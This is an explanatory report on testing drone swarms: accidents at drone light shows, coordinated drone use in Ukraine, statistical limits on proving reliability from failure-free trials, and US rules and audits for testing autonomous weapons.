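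Detecting an exact common shift requires information outside the satellite signals. In another simulated test in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, four of the eight drones used cameras to find their positions from landmarks. They helped the other four correct their positions to within about 7 centimeters, despite a false drift of 3.2 meters. The cameras were accurate only within about 4 meters, because beyond that the landmarks began to leave their view. The swarm also depends on the camera drones, so testers need to check what happens when one of them gets its position wrong.

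False messages between drones are a related problem. Digital signatures can stop an outsider from posing as a member of the swarm, but they don't verify that a message is true, and a captured drone may still hold valid keys.

Testers can feed false navigation data into the flight software without broadcasting it, which avoids the risk to other aircraft. They can then measure how far the swarm moves before an alarm or an independent position check stops it. Without such a check, the swarm may keep flying until its batteries run out. At 10 meters per second, a drone with 20 minutes of power can travel 12 kilometers.

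## What accidents and combat use reveal

The best records of failures in large groups of drones come from light shows, because accident investigators examine those failures and publish their findings. Show drones are a fleet rather than a swarm, so their accidents reveal little about flocking rules, but they do show what happens when hundreds of cheap, nearly identical aircraft meet the same problem at once, as a swarm could.

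| Show | Drones | Fell or ditched | Problem they shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, July 2023 | 500 | 427 | Wind above the drones' limit |
| Orlando, December 2024 | 498 | About 48 | Missing flight-path file and misaligned show |
| Sydney, May 2026 | About 1,000 | 89 | Radio interference, according to the operator |

### Melbourne: one wind limit

In *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the Melbourne losses to wind. The manufacturer's wind limit for the drones was 8 meters per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 meters per second at ground level, and an earlier gust had reached 15. The pilot remarked that the wind was probably stronger at show height, but the crew took no more readings.

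The drones took off and formed ten layers of 50 above the launch site. Just before they moved out over the harbor, the control software listed 123 of them as out of position. Over the water, the wind rose from 8.3 to 18.5 meters per second in 40 seconds. Drones from the upper layers dropped into the lower ones and collided, and up to 397 were out of position at once. The pilot ordered the whole group to hold its position. Even at full power, the motors could not both resist the wind and keep the drones up, so most sank into the harbor.

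The ATSB concluded that sending up one drone beforehand to measure the wind would very likely have revealed the problem. The operator had added this option to its wind plan five weeks earlier but not to its checklists, and neither pilot knew about it. The operator has since introduced a wind test at show height, according to the ATSB's *No trigger in key operational documents to use weather drone*. The crew had flown a test the night before, but high wind forced them to reduce it to ten drones hovering at 10 meters. That test could check for radio interference near the launch site, but not whether 500 drones could hold formation over the harbor.

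The pilots had another chance to stop the show after takeoff, because the control software displayed the wind speed, which it estimated from how far the drones were leaning and how hard their motors were running. A software update had added the display, but the operator gave no formal training on the update, and neither pilot knew the display was there. It also gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit. The pilot told investigators that seeing the wind speed would probably have been reason enough to end the show.

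The software also listed each out-of-position drone separately, in a category meant only for monitoring, and the pilot was supposed to step in only if a drone kept moving farther away. That is reasonable for one drone, but the screen had no separate warning for 123 drones out of position at once. The ATSB recommended an alarm for excessive wind. An alarm based on how many drones report the same error seems at least as useful, because it would also respond to causes nobody had anticipated.

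The crew was busy and under pressure. The port had given them a 15-minute window, and the client and the company's new managers wanted the show to go ahead. The copilot, who was also the company's chief pilot, repeatedly called the conditions suitable. The pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show to avoid a boat's mast. A test team working to a fixed date in front of senior officers could face similar pressure.

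### Orlando: one setup error

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the Orlando accident in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. Because the report is preliminary, its account of the causes could still change. Shortly before the show, about five of the 500 drones failed to accept their launch data. The crew worked on the network and restarted the whole fleet. All but two drones then showed green, and the crew removed those two.

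The drones had not received the file containing their final flight paths. They rose unevenly, shifted position and height as they moved into the first picture, and collided. One hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries.

The show had also rotated by 7 degrees, which brought the geofence, the virtual boundary meant to contain the drones, too close to the audience. The crew had set it to 5 meters instead of the company's usual 1 meter, which reduced the safety area further. A rotation of 7 degrees moves a point 100 meters from the center by about 12 meters. It leaves the distances between drones unchanged, as a navigation error shared by every drone would, so checking those distances would not reveal the problem.

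Comparing the files on the drones with the final version would have caught the first error. The Melbourne crew made this check and confirmed that all 500 drones had the right program. In Orlando, the green lights evidently showed only that the drones were ready to fly, not that they would fly the right show. Checking the positions of a few known points against a site plan would have caught the rotation.

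The uneven takeoff was a last warning before the collisions. After them, the pilot decided that continuing the show was safer than pausing it, given the steps a pause required and the paths the drones would have to take. The remaining drones landed without further trouble, so the decision may well have been right. But it suggests that the crew had no quick way to stop several hundred drones safely. After the Melbourne show, its operator added several points during launch at which the crew must decide whether to continue. A swarm needs similar points, and testers should practice stopping at each one with the full group.

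### Sydney: one radio environment

The NSW Government announced 22 shows with 1,000 drones each in *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay*. Eighty-three drones fell into the water and six onto a boardwalk during the 7:30 p.m. show on May 25, 2026, according to Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026). No injuries were reported. Nelson's *Earth-Bound* (2026) reports that the organizers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

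The operator, Skymagic, said the radio environment had changed unexpectedly after takeoff. According to DroneXL (2026), the company said this made the drones' positions less accurate and triggered their automatic safety procedures, and that the interference was not deliberate. Skymagic also said no drone had left the show's safety boundary, in a statement quoted in Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*.

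So far, the operator is the only source for this explanation. The ATSB (2026) has opened an investigation, which it expected to complete in the last quarter of the year. It has initially classified the accident partly as a data-link problem, but this is not a finding.

Radio interference could have this effect by blocking position corrections like those used in the Melbourne show. Ordinary satellite positions can be several meters off, which is too much for drones flying about 1.5 meters apart, so a ground station sent the Melbourne drones corrections that reduced the error to centimeters. If the Sydney drones relied on a similar link and lost it, errors of several meters could have returned within a tightly packed formation.

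A radio scan before takeoff could have missed this problem, since the change reportedly came later. The crew would have needed to monitor the signals throughout the flight. They could also have rehearsed over an empty area, degrading the position data of many drones at once to see where they came down.

Safety procedures for a single drone don't always work for a group. The Melbourne drones could return to the launch site automatically, but the ATSB notes that ordering all of them back at once would probably have caused many collisions. In *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and give far less attention to what an aircraft does after one. The gap seems wider for groups, because each drone's emergency landing can put it in another drone's path.

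### Why spare drones did not help

Spare drones help only when drones fail for separate reasons. In Melbourne, where 85% of the fleet went into the harbor, launching another 100 drones would probably have lost about 85 more. Switching to another model from the same manufacturer would not have helped either, because all the manufacturer's drones had the same wind limit. Common-cause failures like these also change what testers can conclude from a given number of successful trials.

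A common cause can bring down only some of the drones. In Orlando and Sydney, a single problem apparently affected the whole group, but about 90% of the drones did not crash. Small differences in position, hardware or timing may decide which ones fail. Someone who saw only the total might mistake 89 losses out of 1,000 for an ordinary 9% failure rate and plan to launch 10% more drones next time.

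The timing and type of errors usually reveal a common cause. In Melbourne, the pilot saw up to ten autopilot failures at once, having never before seen more than one at a time. Test records should give the time and type of every fault. If 20 drones fail within the same ten seconds, the team should first look for a single fault, but if they fail at scattered times over 50 flights, there may be 20 separate faults to find.

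Testers can also look for common causes of failure by listing everything the drones share, such as a wind limit, a mission file, a source of position corrections or a software version. They can then make each one fail for the whole group, in simulation or over an empty range. This list is much shorter than a list of the ways individual drones can fail.

A swarm might have fared better than the shows did in some of these accidents. Drones that sense their neighbors could have moved apart in Orlando. But no coordination rule could have given the Melbourne drones more thrust, and drones that tried to stay near a neighbor blown off course might have followed it. A swarm also has common causes of failure that a show lacks, because its drones depend on the same coordination rules and on one another's messages.

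### Coordinated groups in the war in Ukraine

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) concludes that neither Russia nor Ukraine yet uses true swarms at scale, though news reports often call any large drone attack a swarm. It argues that Russia's attacks with hundreds of Shahed drones are salvos, because the drones generally follow assigned routes and no public evidence shows them reassigning tasks after losses. Ukraine used 117 drones against Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, but those did not act as a collective either.

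Smaller groups of drones do coordinate. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* summarizes a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report on software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. It says analysts consider Ukraine's use of the software the first known routine use of swarming in combat. A Ukrainian officer said that one unit had used it more than a hundred times in a year, usually with three drones. Other units had used as many as eight. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, which reposts part of the Journal's article, cites Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, as the source for tests with up to 25 drones.

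In the missions the officer described, a person chose the area and gave the command to attack, and the drones set the order and timing among themselves. Swarmer says its drones can also adapt when one runs low on battery (Cherevko, 2025, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*). The company says that a person must authorize every attack. These accounts are less clear about whether that person always decides after seeing the target or sometimes gives the command in advance. This matters for testing because a person who approves an attack in advance can't catch a mistake the swarm makes later.

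Swarmer's own figures are much larger. Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) quotes Kupriienko as saying that front-line users had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software, and reports that it cut the crew for a mission from nine people to three. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, put the total at more than 100,000 combat missions. They develop such systems, and they too say that the operator makes the final decision to attack.

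razomua.media's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq* describes the total as Swarmer's main argument to investors, at a time when the company had annual revenue of $310,000 and a loss of $8.5 million. The total could still be accurate, but a mission "supported" by the software might involve one drone or eight, and the total doesn't show how often a group failed to coordinate.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a different use, in which groups of cargo drones take off one after another and fly to a chosen point without GPS. Software plans all the routes to prevent collisions, and an operator takes manual control of each drone for the last few minutes. This sounds closer to a fleet than a swarm, because the ministry does not mention drones adjusting to one another in flight.

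The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but it doesn't report losses. If a unit went from 100 deliveries in 110 flights to 200 in 300, its deliveries would double while its success rate fell from 91% to 67%. A commander might reasonably accept that trade with cheap drones, but a tester would still want to know what happened on the 100 flights that failed.

These accounts describe only one specific failure of coordination. SAN reports that Swarmer's drones at first overloaded their networks by sending one another too much information. Northrop Grumman's team had a similar problem in DARPA's field experiments, but with a few tens of robots. If the early combat groups were as small as the later ones, the overload in Ukraine occurred with far fewer drones, which would be a reason to measure radio traffic even in tests of three or four drones.

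### Combat as evidence

Combat involves ordinary users, real weather and an opponent trying to make the swarm fail, all of which most tests lack. If a unit keeps choosing to use the software after a hundred missions, the unit probably finds it useful, and no simulator can provide that form of validation. However, the evidence covers groups of three to eight drones, so it can't show how 50 would behave.

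Finding out why a drone failed is much harder in combat. If three drones leave and one returns, an operator several kilometers away may see only that two signals disappeared. Enemy fire, jamming or an empty battery may have brought the drones down, or they may have collided with each other. Jamming can also cause a collision by delaying the drones' messages, so a loss may have more than one cause.

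Investigators of the light shows had far more evidence. For Melbourne, they had a recording of the control screen, footage from six security cameras and the manufacturer's help. They could rule out false navigation signals partly because the drones' positions on the screen matched those in the footage. Even so, the operator could download flight logs only from drones that had stayed out of the water, at most 73 of the 500, and divers never found 191 drones. In Orlando, the operator recovered about 42 of the affected drones and sent their data cards to the NTSB, but a military unit can rarely search a battlefield for such cards.

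Logs from surviving drones can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 drones take off in groups and 650 return. Enemy action brings down 300 of the others, and the remaining 50 collide with one another. The 650 surviving logs would contain no collisions, even though collisions caused one loss in seven. Drones that explode on reaching their target destroy their logs even when they succeed. Data sent by radio during the flight can fill some of the gap, but jamming may cut that link when the record matters most.

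A unit could learn more by comparing coordinated groups with drones of the same type flown individually in the same area and week. If the groups lost noticeably more drones, coordination might be the reason, although a group may also be easier for the enemy to spot. The unit would need to count every drone launched and every drone that came back, including those from missions nobody wanted to publicize.

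Even a complete count would need to identify the software version used on each mission. Swarmer's missions go back to April 2024, and its software has presumably changed many times since then. Combining all the missions could hide both faults that the company has since fixed and faults that an update introduced.

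## How much a given number of trials can prove

A record of successful flights can support a reliability claim if the team logs every flight, keeps the software the same and decides beforehand what counts as a failure. For a swarm, a failure might be any collision, or a split that lasts longer than ten seconds. Even if no flight fails, the number of flights limits how strong the claim can be.

### The bound when nothing fails

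Suppose a swarm has the same probability *p* of failing on every flight, and the outcome of one flight has no bearing on the next. The chance that it completes *n* flights in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A swarm that fails on 1% of its flights has slightly less than a 5% chance of completing 299 in a row. If a swarm does complete 299, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. In general, the bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a 5% chance:

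$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody had in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate, 95% confidence |
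|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Choi and colleagues flew their real swarm five times, and Hickling and colleagues completed 50 trials with two drones. Neither set of trials could rule out a failure rate of 5%.

The 95% means that if the swarm's true failure rate were at the bound, 95% of such campaigns would include at least one failure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for any confidence level. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 flights without a failure at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%.

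A good swarm can easily fail such a test. A swarm that fails on 0.5% of flights, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 without a failure. A team can allow for one failure by planning 473 flights, but it must decide this in advance. If it adds flights only after seeing a failure, a bad swarm gets a second chance to pass, and the real confidence is below 95%.

### What counts as one trial

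The eight quadrotors in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* detected all 140 forced collisions. If those were 140 independent trials, the chance of missing a collision is below 2.1%, with 95% confidence. If only the six full-swarm flights count as independent, the upper limit on that chance rises to 39%.

Whether to count drone flights or group flights as trials depends on the failure. A worn-out motor on one drone does not wear out the others, so each drone's flight is close to a separate trial. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, includes durability and reliability testing in its criteria for Amazon's MK27-2 delivery drone. Such testing can show how dependable one aircraft is, but a split or an oscillation involves the whole group. The drones share the same wind, radio channel and software, and they react to one another, so a trial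 of emergent behavior is usually one group flight. The loss of 427 drones to wind in Melbourne likewise counts as one failed show.

Many failures fall somewhere in between. For these, survey statisticians have a rough correction:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of individual drone flights, *m* is the number of drones per group and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two drones in the same group. If groups of 50 drones fly 300 times, they make 15,000 individual drone flights. With a correlation of only 0.1, these provide as much information as about 2,500 independent flights, and with a correlation of 1, as much as 300.

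The outcomes of group flights can also depend on one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that failures cluster when a system stays in conditions it handles badly, or when one error corrupts its internal state. Successes can cluster too, so ten flights on the same calm afternoon may add little more evidence than one. Even 300 flights in June may provide no evidence of how the swarm would perform in November. A team can make its trials more independent by restarting every drone between flights and by spreading the flights over many days, sites and hardware batches.

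### Five messages in a row

The rule that Phillips and colleagues proposed for lost messages also assumes that each loss is independent of the others. At their 40% loss rate, the chance of losing five messages in a row would then be about 1%.

Suppose instead that in 5% of encounters the whole channel is out for long enough to block all five. To keep the average loss at 40%, the drones must lose about 36.8% of messages the rest of the time. The chance of losing all five is then

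$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.368^5 \approx 0.056$$

The chance that at least one message arrives falls from 99% to about 94%, so the risk of missing the warning is more than five times as high. With these outages, sending ten messages would only reduce that risk to 5%, compared with 0.01% if losses were independent. An outage also affects every pair of drones at once, so a collision could involve the whole group.

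The 140 successes do not rule out such outages, because they came from only six flights. If the attempts were independent, outages affecting 5% of them would almost certainly have hit at least one, but if outages instead affect 5% of whole flights, all six flights would escape them 74% of the time. The flight logs could help settle the question, because they should record how often five messages in a row went missing.

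### What 300 flights would cost

Cheap drones make it more affordable to fly a group many times. Suppose a team flies 50 drones 300 times, loses 5% of them on each flight and pays $5,000 per drone. It loses 750 drones, worth $3.75 million. At $1 million per aircraft, the same losses would cost $750 million. The team has accepted these losses in advance, so a flight with two or three missing drones still counts as a success if the group stays coordinated.

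Drones are only part of the cost. Preparing 50 aircraft took the Naval Postgraduate School team almost four hours. At one flight per working day, 300 flights would take 60 weeks. If the range, crew and data analysis cost $20,000 a day, they would add $6 million, more than the cost of the lost drones. Phillips and colleagues say field experiments take a lot of time and money, and they flew only eight drones.

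Software updates are a bigger problem. If the developers release a new version every four weeks, the team can fly each version only 20 times. Twenty clean flights support a failure rate below 14%, far from 1%. To complete 300 flights on one version, the team would need to fly 15 times a day, probably with several crews and ranges, or persuade the developers to freeze the software for more than a year.

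Expendable drones therefore make a 1% claim affordable for a program that can keep its software unchanged throughout the trials. A 0.1% claim would take 3,000 flights, $37.5 million in lost drones and, at one flight per working day, more than 11 years.

### Limits on proving very low failure rates

A user might accept a swarm that fails one mission in a hundred, but not one that flies into a crowd once in a thousand flights. To support a claim that this happens less than once in a million flights, a team would need about three million flights in which it never happened, and would lose $37.5 billion worth of drones.

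Butler and Finelli described this problem in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for one failure is more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

They also warned against assuming independence to get around the limit. Suppose a system runs several versions of a program that can outvote one another's errors, and each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about 3 times in 100 million hours. But if a shared weakness makes them fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably not reveal it, and the estimate that assumed independence would be too low by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment they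 cite, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Drones that all run the same code are even less likely to fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for someone with no other information, a period without failures gives only even odds that an equally long failure-free period will follow. After 300 flights without a failure, that person should give the next 300 about a 50% chance of all being free of failures.

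Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

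In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back and wrote that the basic problem remained, but that they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all systems. How much a team can show depends on its budget and the kind of system. They noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt is then whether the test equipment is correct and recognizes every failure. A team could probably simulate three million swarm flights, but more runs would not correct an error in the simulator's model of radio or wind.

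### Letting earlier evidence reduce the count

The zero-failure bound leaves out what the team knew before the first flight, including proofs, simulations and tests on hardware rigs. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. The team then updates the prior with the test results. But few teams could justify a complete prior, and when the tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on which prior they choose.

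Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. It asks only for a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal. Of all the priors that fit this belief, it uses the one that gives the least favorable answer. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is below a required limit *p* is at least

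$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

where ε is the design goal and θ is the prior confidence that the system meets it. In this worst case, a good system only just meets the goal, and a bad one only just misses the required limit, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the usual calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The formula requires 69 million if the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident of that.

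The same formula can be applied to a swarm with a required limit of 1% and a design goal of 0.1%:

| Prior confidence that the swarm meets the 0.1% goal | Clean flights needed for 95% confidence in the 1% limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

A strong prior reduces the number of flights needed from 299 to 83, but those flights raise the team's confidence only from 90% to 95%. Most of that confidence comes from the prior, so the team has to justify it as carefully as the flight results. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems that proved safe in long use after similar checks. No such record seems to exist for drone swarms, and the swarm controllers that performed best in simulation have sometimes not been the best on real robots. A 90% prior for emergent behavior would therefore be hard to defend today. It may be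 more reasonable for a simple collision monitor whose code engineers can verify.

The method also becomes strict after a failure. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, a car with one fatality needs 3.9 billion miles to meet a tighter limit, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. The belief that the car is extremely safe doesn't specify how safe, and the worst case for the calculation is a car so safe that a fatality would be almost impossible. The fatality therefore counts heavily against that belief.

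Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor doubts that trials are independent, confidence can rise for a while and then fall as trials without failures accumulate. A very long run without failures may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that the tests are too easy or that the testers are missing failures. Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that the software has no faults but thinks there is a 10% chance that one failure makes another more likely. By Salako and Zhao's formula, trials without failures can never alone guarantee more than about 87.5% confidence. A few isolated failures can sometimes leave the assessor more confident than none would, because they are evidence that failures don't cluster.

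In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs that record a failure without its type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A collision monitor can fail by stopping a drone needlessly or by missing a real collision, so a swarm's log should distinguish the two.

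### Old trials and new software

The simplest rule is to restart the count of trials after an update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. Under this rule, even the 140 forced collisions can't be counted together, because Phillips and colleagues changed the software between two phases of flights. If three of the six full-swarm flights came after the change, the bound for the final version would be 63%.

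The rule makes sense because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a system. But discarding every old flight after a trivial change would waste evidence, so Zhao and colleagues extended their method to count old trials in part, depending on how sure the team is that the new version is no worse.

Suppose the old version of a swarm completed the 83 clean flights from the earlier example, with a 90% prior. Their formula gives the number of clean flights that the new version needs to support the same claim:

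| Confidence that the update is no worse | New clean flights needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 24 |
| 95% | 91 |
| 80% | 218 |

At 95%, the team would do better to ignore the old flights and test the new version from scratch, which takes 83 flights. That number is based on the team already being 90% confident that the new version itself meets the 0.1% goal, while the table is based only on the weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. A team that can justify the stronger belief should use it.

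Old trials also lose value when the software stays the same but the conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter trials replaced only about 120 summer ones. They left cases where both the conditions and the software change to future work.

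For a swarm, 99% confidence in an update is hard to justify, since a new version can break functions that used to work, as happened with the F-35. But a team could justify high confidence in some updates by replaying the sensor readings and messages from old flights through the new software. If every drone issues the same commands at the same moments, those flights would have gone the same way with the new version. A change to the format of the maintenance log might pass this check, but a change to the flocking rules would not, because the first different command would move a drone off its recorded path, its neighbors would react, and the rest of the recording would no longer apply. After that kind of update, the team should expect to restart its count of trials.

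## Release rules, audits and assurance cases

A team needs permission to field the swarm even after finishing its trials. Officials use written rules to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for the intended use. For armed swarms in the United States, the most important rule is a directive on autonomous weapons.

### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a reconnaissance swarm, even though a falling drone can injure someone.

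Both kinds of weapon need realistic developmental and operational testing, including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Flights in calm weather with working radios would not meet that standard for a swarm, since jamming is an obvious countermeasure. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or ask the operator for further input.

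The directive requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it gives no figures and does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. A team with 20 clean flights and a team with 300 could both say they had met the requirement, although the first team could not rule out a 10% failure rate.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised defensive weapons are exempt. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even through a prototyping effort, but it does not include tests, exercises or experiments. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements.

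Changes made after initial operational testing need tests to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers also have to identify any new operating states, which for a swarm might include a new way of regrouping after losing contact. If an update changes how the system moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test. Much of this testing happens only "as directed by" DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing, so it depends on that office noticing the change.

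The directive also requires proof that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This requirement is sensible, but correcting the coordination rules may invalidate earlier trials.

There are no separate rules for swarms or for group size, but commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing. On a plain reading, that should prevent a commander from launching 50 drones if testers have flown only ten. Stating the tested size in the approval would be safer, because a unit with 50 drones in storage may not know how many the testers flew.

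### A directive under revision

These requirements come from the January 2023 version of the directive. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on proposed legislation in Congress, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records an enacted provision on notification of waivers under the directive.

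Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* raises a question about swarms that the revision could settle. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

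The answer affects how much review the swarm needs, because a weapon that engages only a target group chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. It also affects the test plan, because a trial with stationary targets would never produce this situation. Testers would have to move the targets while the swarm was on its way and decide beforehand whether continuing the search counted as a failure.

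### Other rules

The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A manual sets binding policy, but teams can generally choose whether to follow guidance such as the Pentagon's guidebook on testing autonomous systems.

The UK Ministry of Defence's main rules on AI are in JSP 936, published in November 2024. They cover AI across defense, not only in weapons, so they can apply to an unarmed swarm. They implement ethical principles from 2022 that require teams to keep testing a system's reliability as it learns or moves into new settings. However, a swarm that follows a few handwritten flocking rules may not count as AI, even though it can oscillate as readily as one controlled by a neural network.

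International rules are much less developed. A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade, and the UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security reports that the talks have made modest progress and that countries still disagree about how to define the weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a growing number of states and organizations want regulation or a ban. Neither would necessarily cover how to test a swarm, because a ban depends on which decisions a weapon is allowed to make, and a swarm can fail to coordinate even if it makes no decisions about targets.

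### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the methods of leading companies. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends four practices:

- Involve testers when planning the program, before the design is settled.
- Test in repeated cycles, and combine developmental with operational testing.
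- Give testers the digital models that the designers use.
- Collect feedback from users throughout.

GAO found some of these practices in the policies for software and urgently needed equipment, but they were largely missing from the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending, and from the plans of the programs GAO reviewed. It made 13 recommendations, mostly for policy changes. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

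The audit compared documents with good practice but did not measure whether weapons tested in these ways fail less often, so it supports the four practices only indirectly. The practices do fit the problems that swarm teams have reported. For example, earlier tests with more robots could have revealed the network failure that Northrop Grumman's team had in DARPA's field experiments.

A second GAO report, from June 2026, examined staff cuts at DOT&E. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the number to 30. The office oversaw 173 programs in May 2025. It then dropped 90, some because they had ended or merged and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. If it added none, it was left with 83 programs, or 2.8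 per civilian post, compared with 1.6 per filled post before the cuts.

Staff at the office, which had just lost most of its workforce, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, including some outside their expertise, and that gaps had appeared in fields such as electronic warfare. A gap there is especially serious for swarms, because jamming can make a reliable swarm split up or collide. The staff also warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. This is their judgment about risk, and Breaking Defense gives no example of a weapon that failed because of the cuts.

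A program that leaves the oversight list still has to meet the directive's testing requirements, but it may lose DOT&E's independent evaluation of the results. The military service that wants the swarm would then have more influence in deciding whether the evidence is sufficient.

### Replicator

Replicator was the Pentagon's largest public effort to field cheap autonomous systems quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), the Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023 and aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. A former defense official said only hundreds had arrived by that deadline.

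Most of the drones the Pentagon named for Replicator were individual models, but it also chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and command. An official said later work would focus on software that lets the systems collaborate. The Congressional Research Service describes swarming as something Replicator could lead to, probably after further advances in AI or communications. The fielding of hundreds of drones therefore doesn't show that the Pentagon fielded a swarm.

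Outsiders have little evidence of how well the systems work. The Pentagon released few details, citing security, and some members of Congress said they had trouble getting information. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation in July 2024 and produced a classified evaluation in September 2025. The secrecy may be justified, since a public list of weaknesses would help an opponent, but it also prevents other swarm developers from learning from any failures the inspectors found.

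### The case for speed

Hegseth estimated that the changes at DOT&E would save $300 million a year, and said the office had redundant functions that affected the military's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a similar argument from a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who said the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast ...". The spokesperson was talking about defenses against drones, but the reasoning applies equally to swarms.

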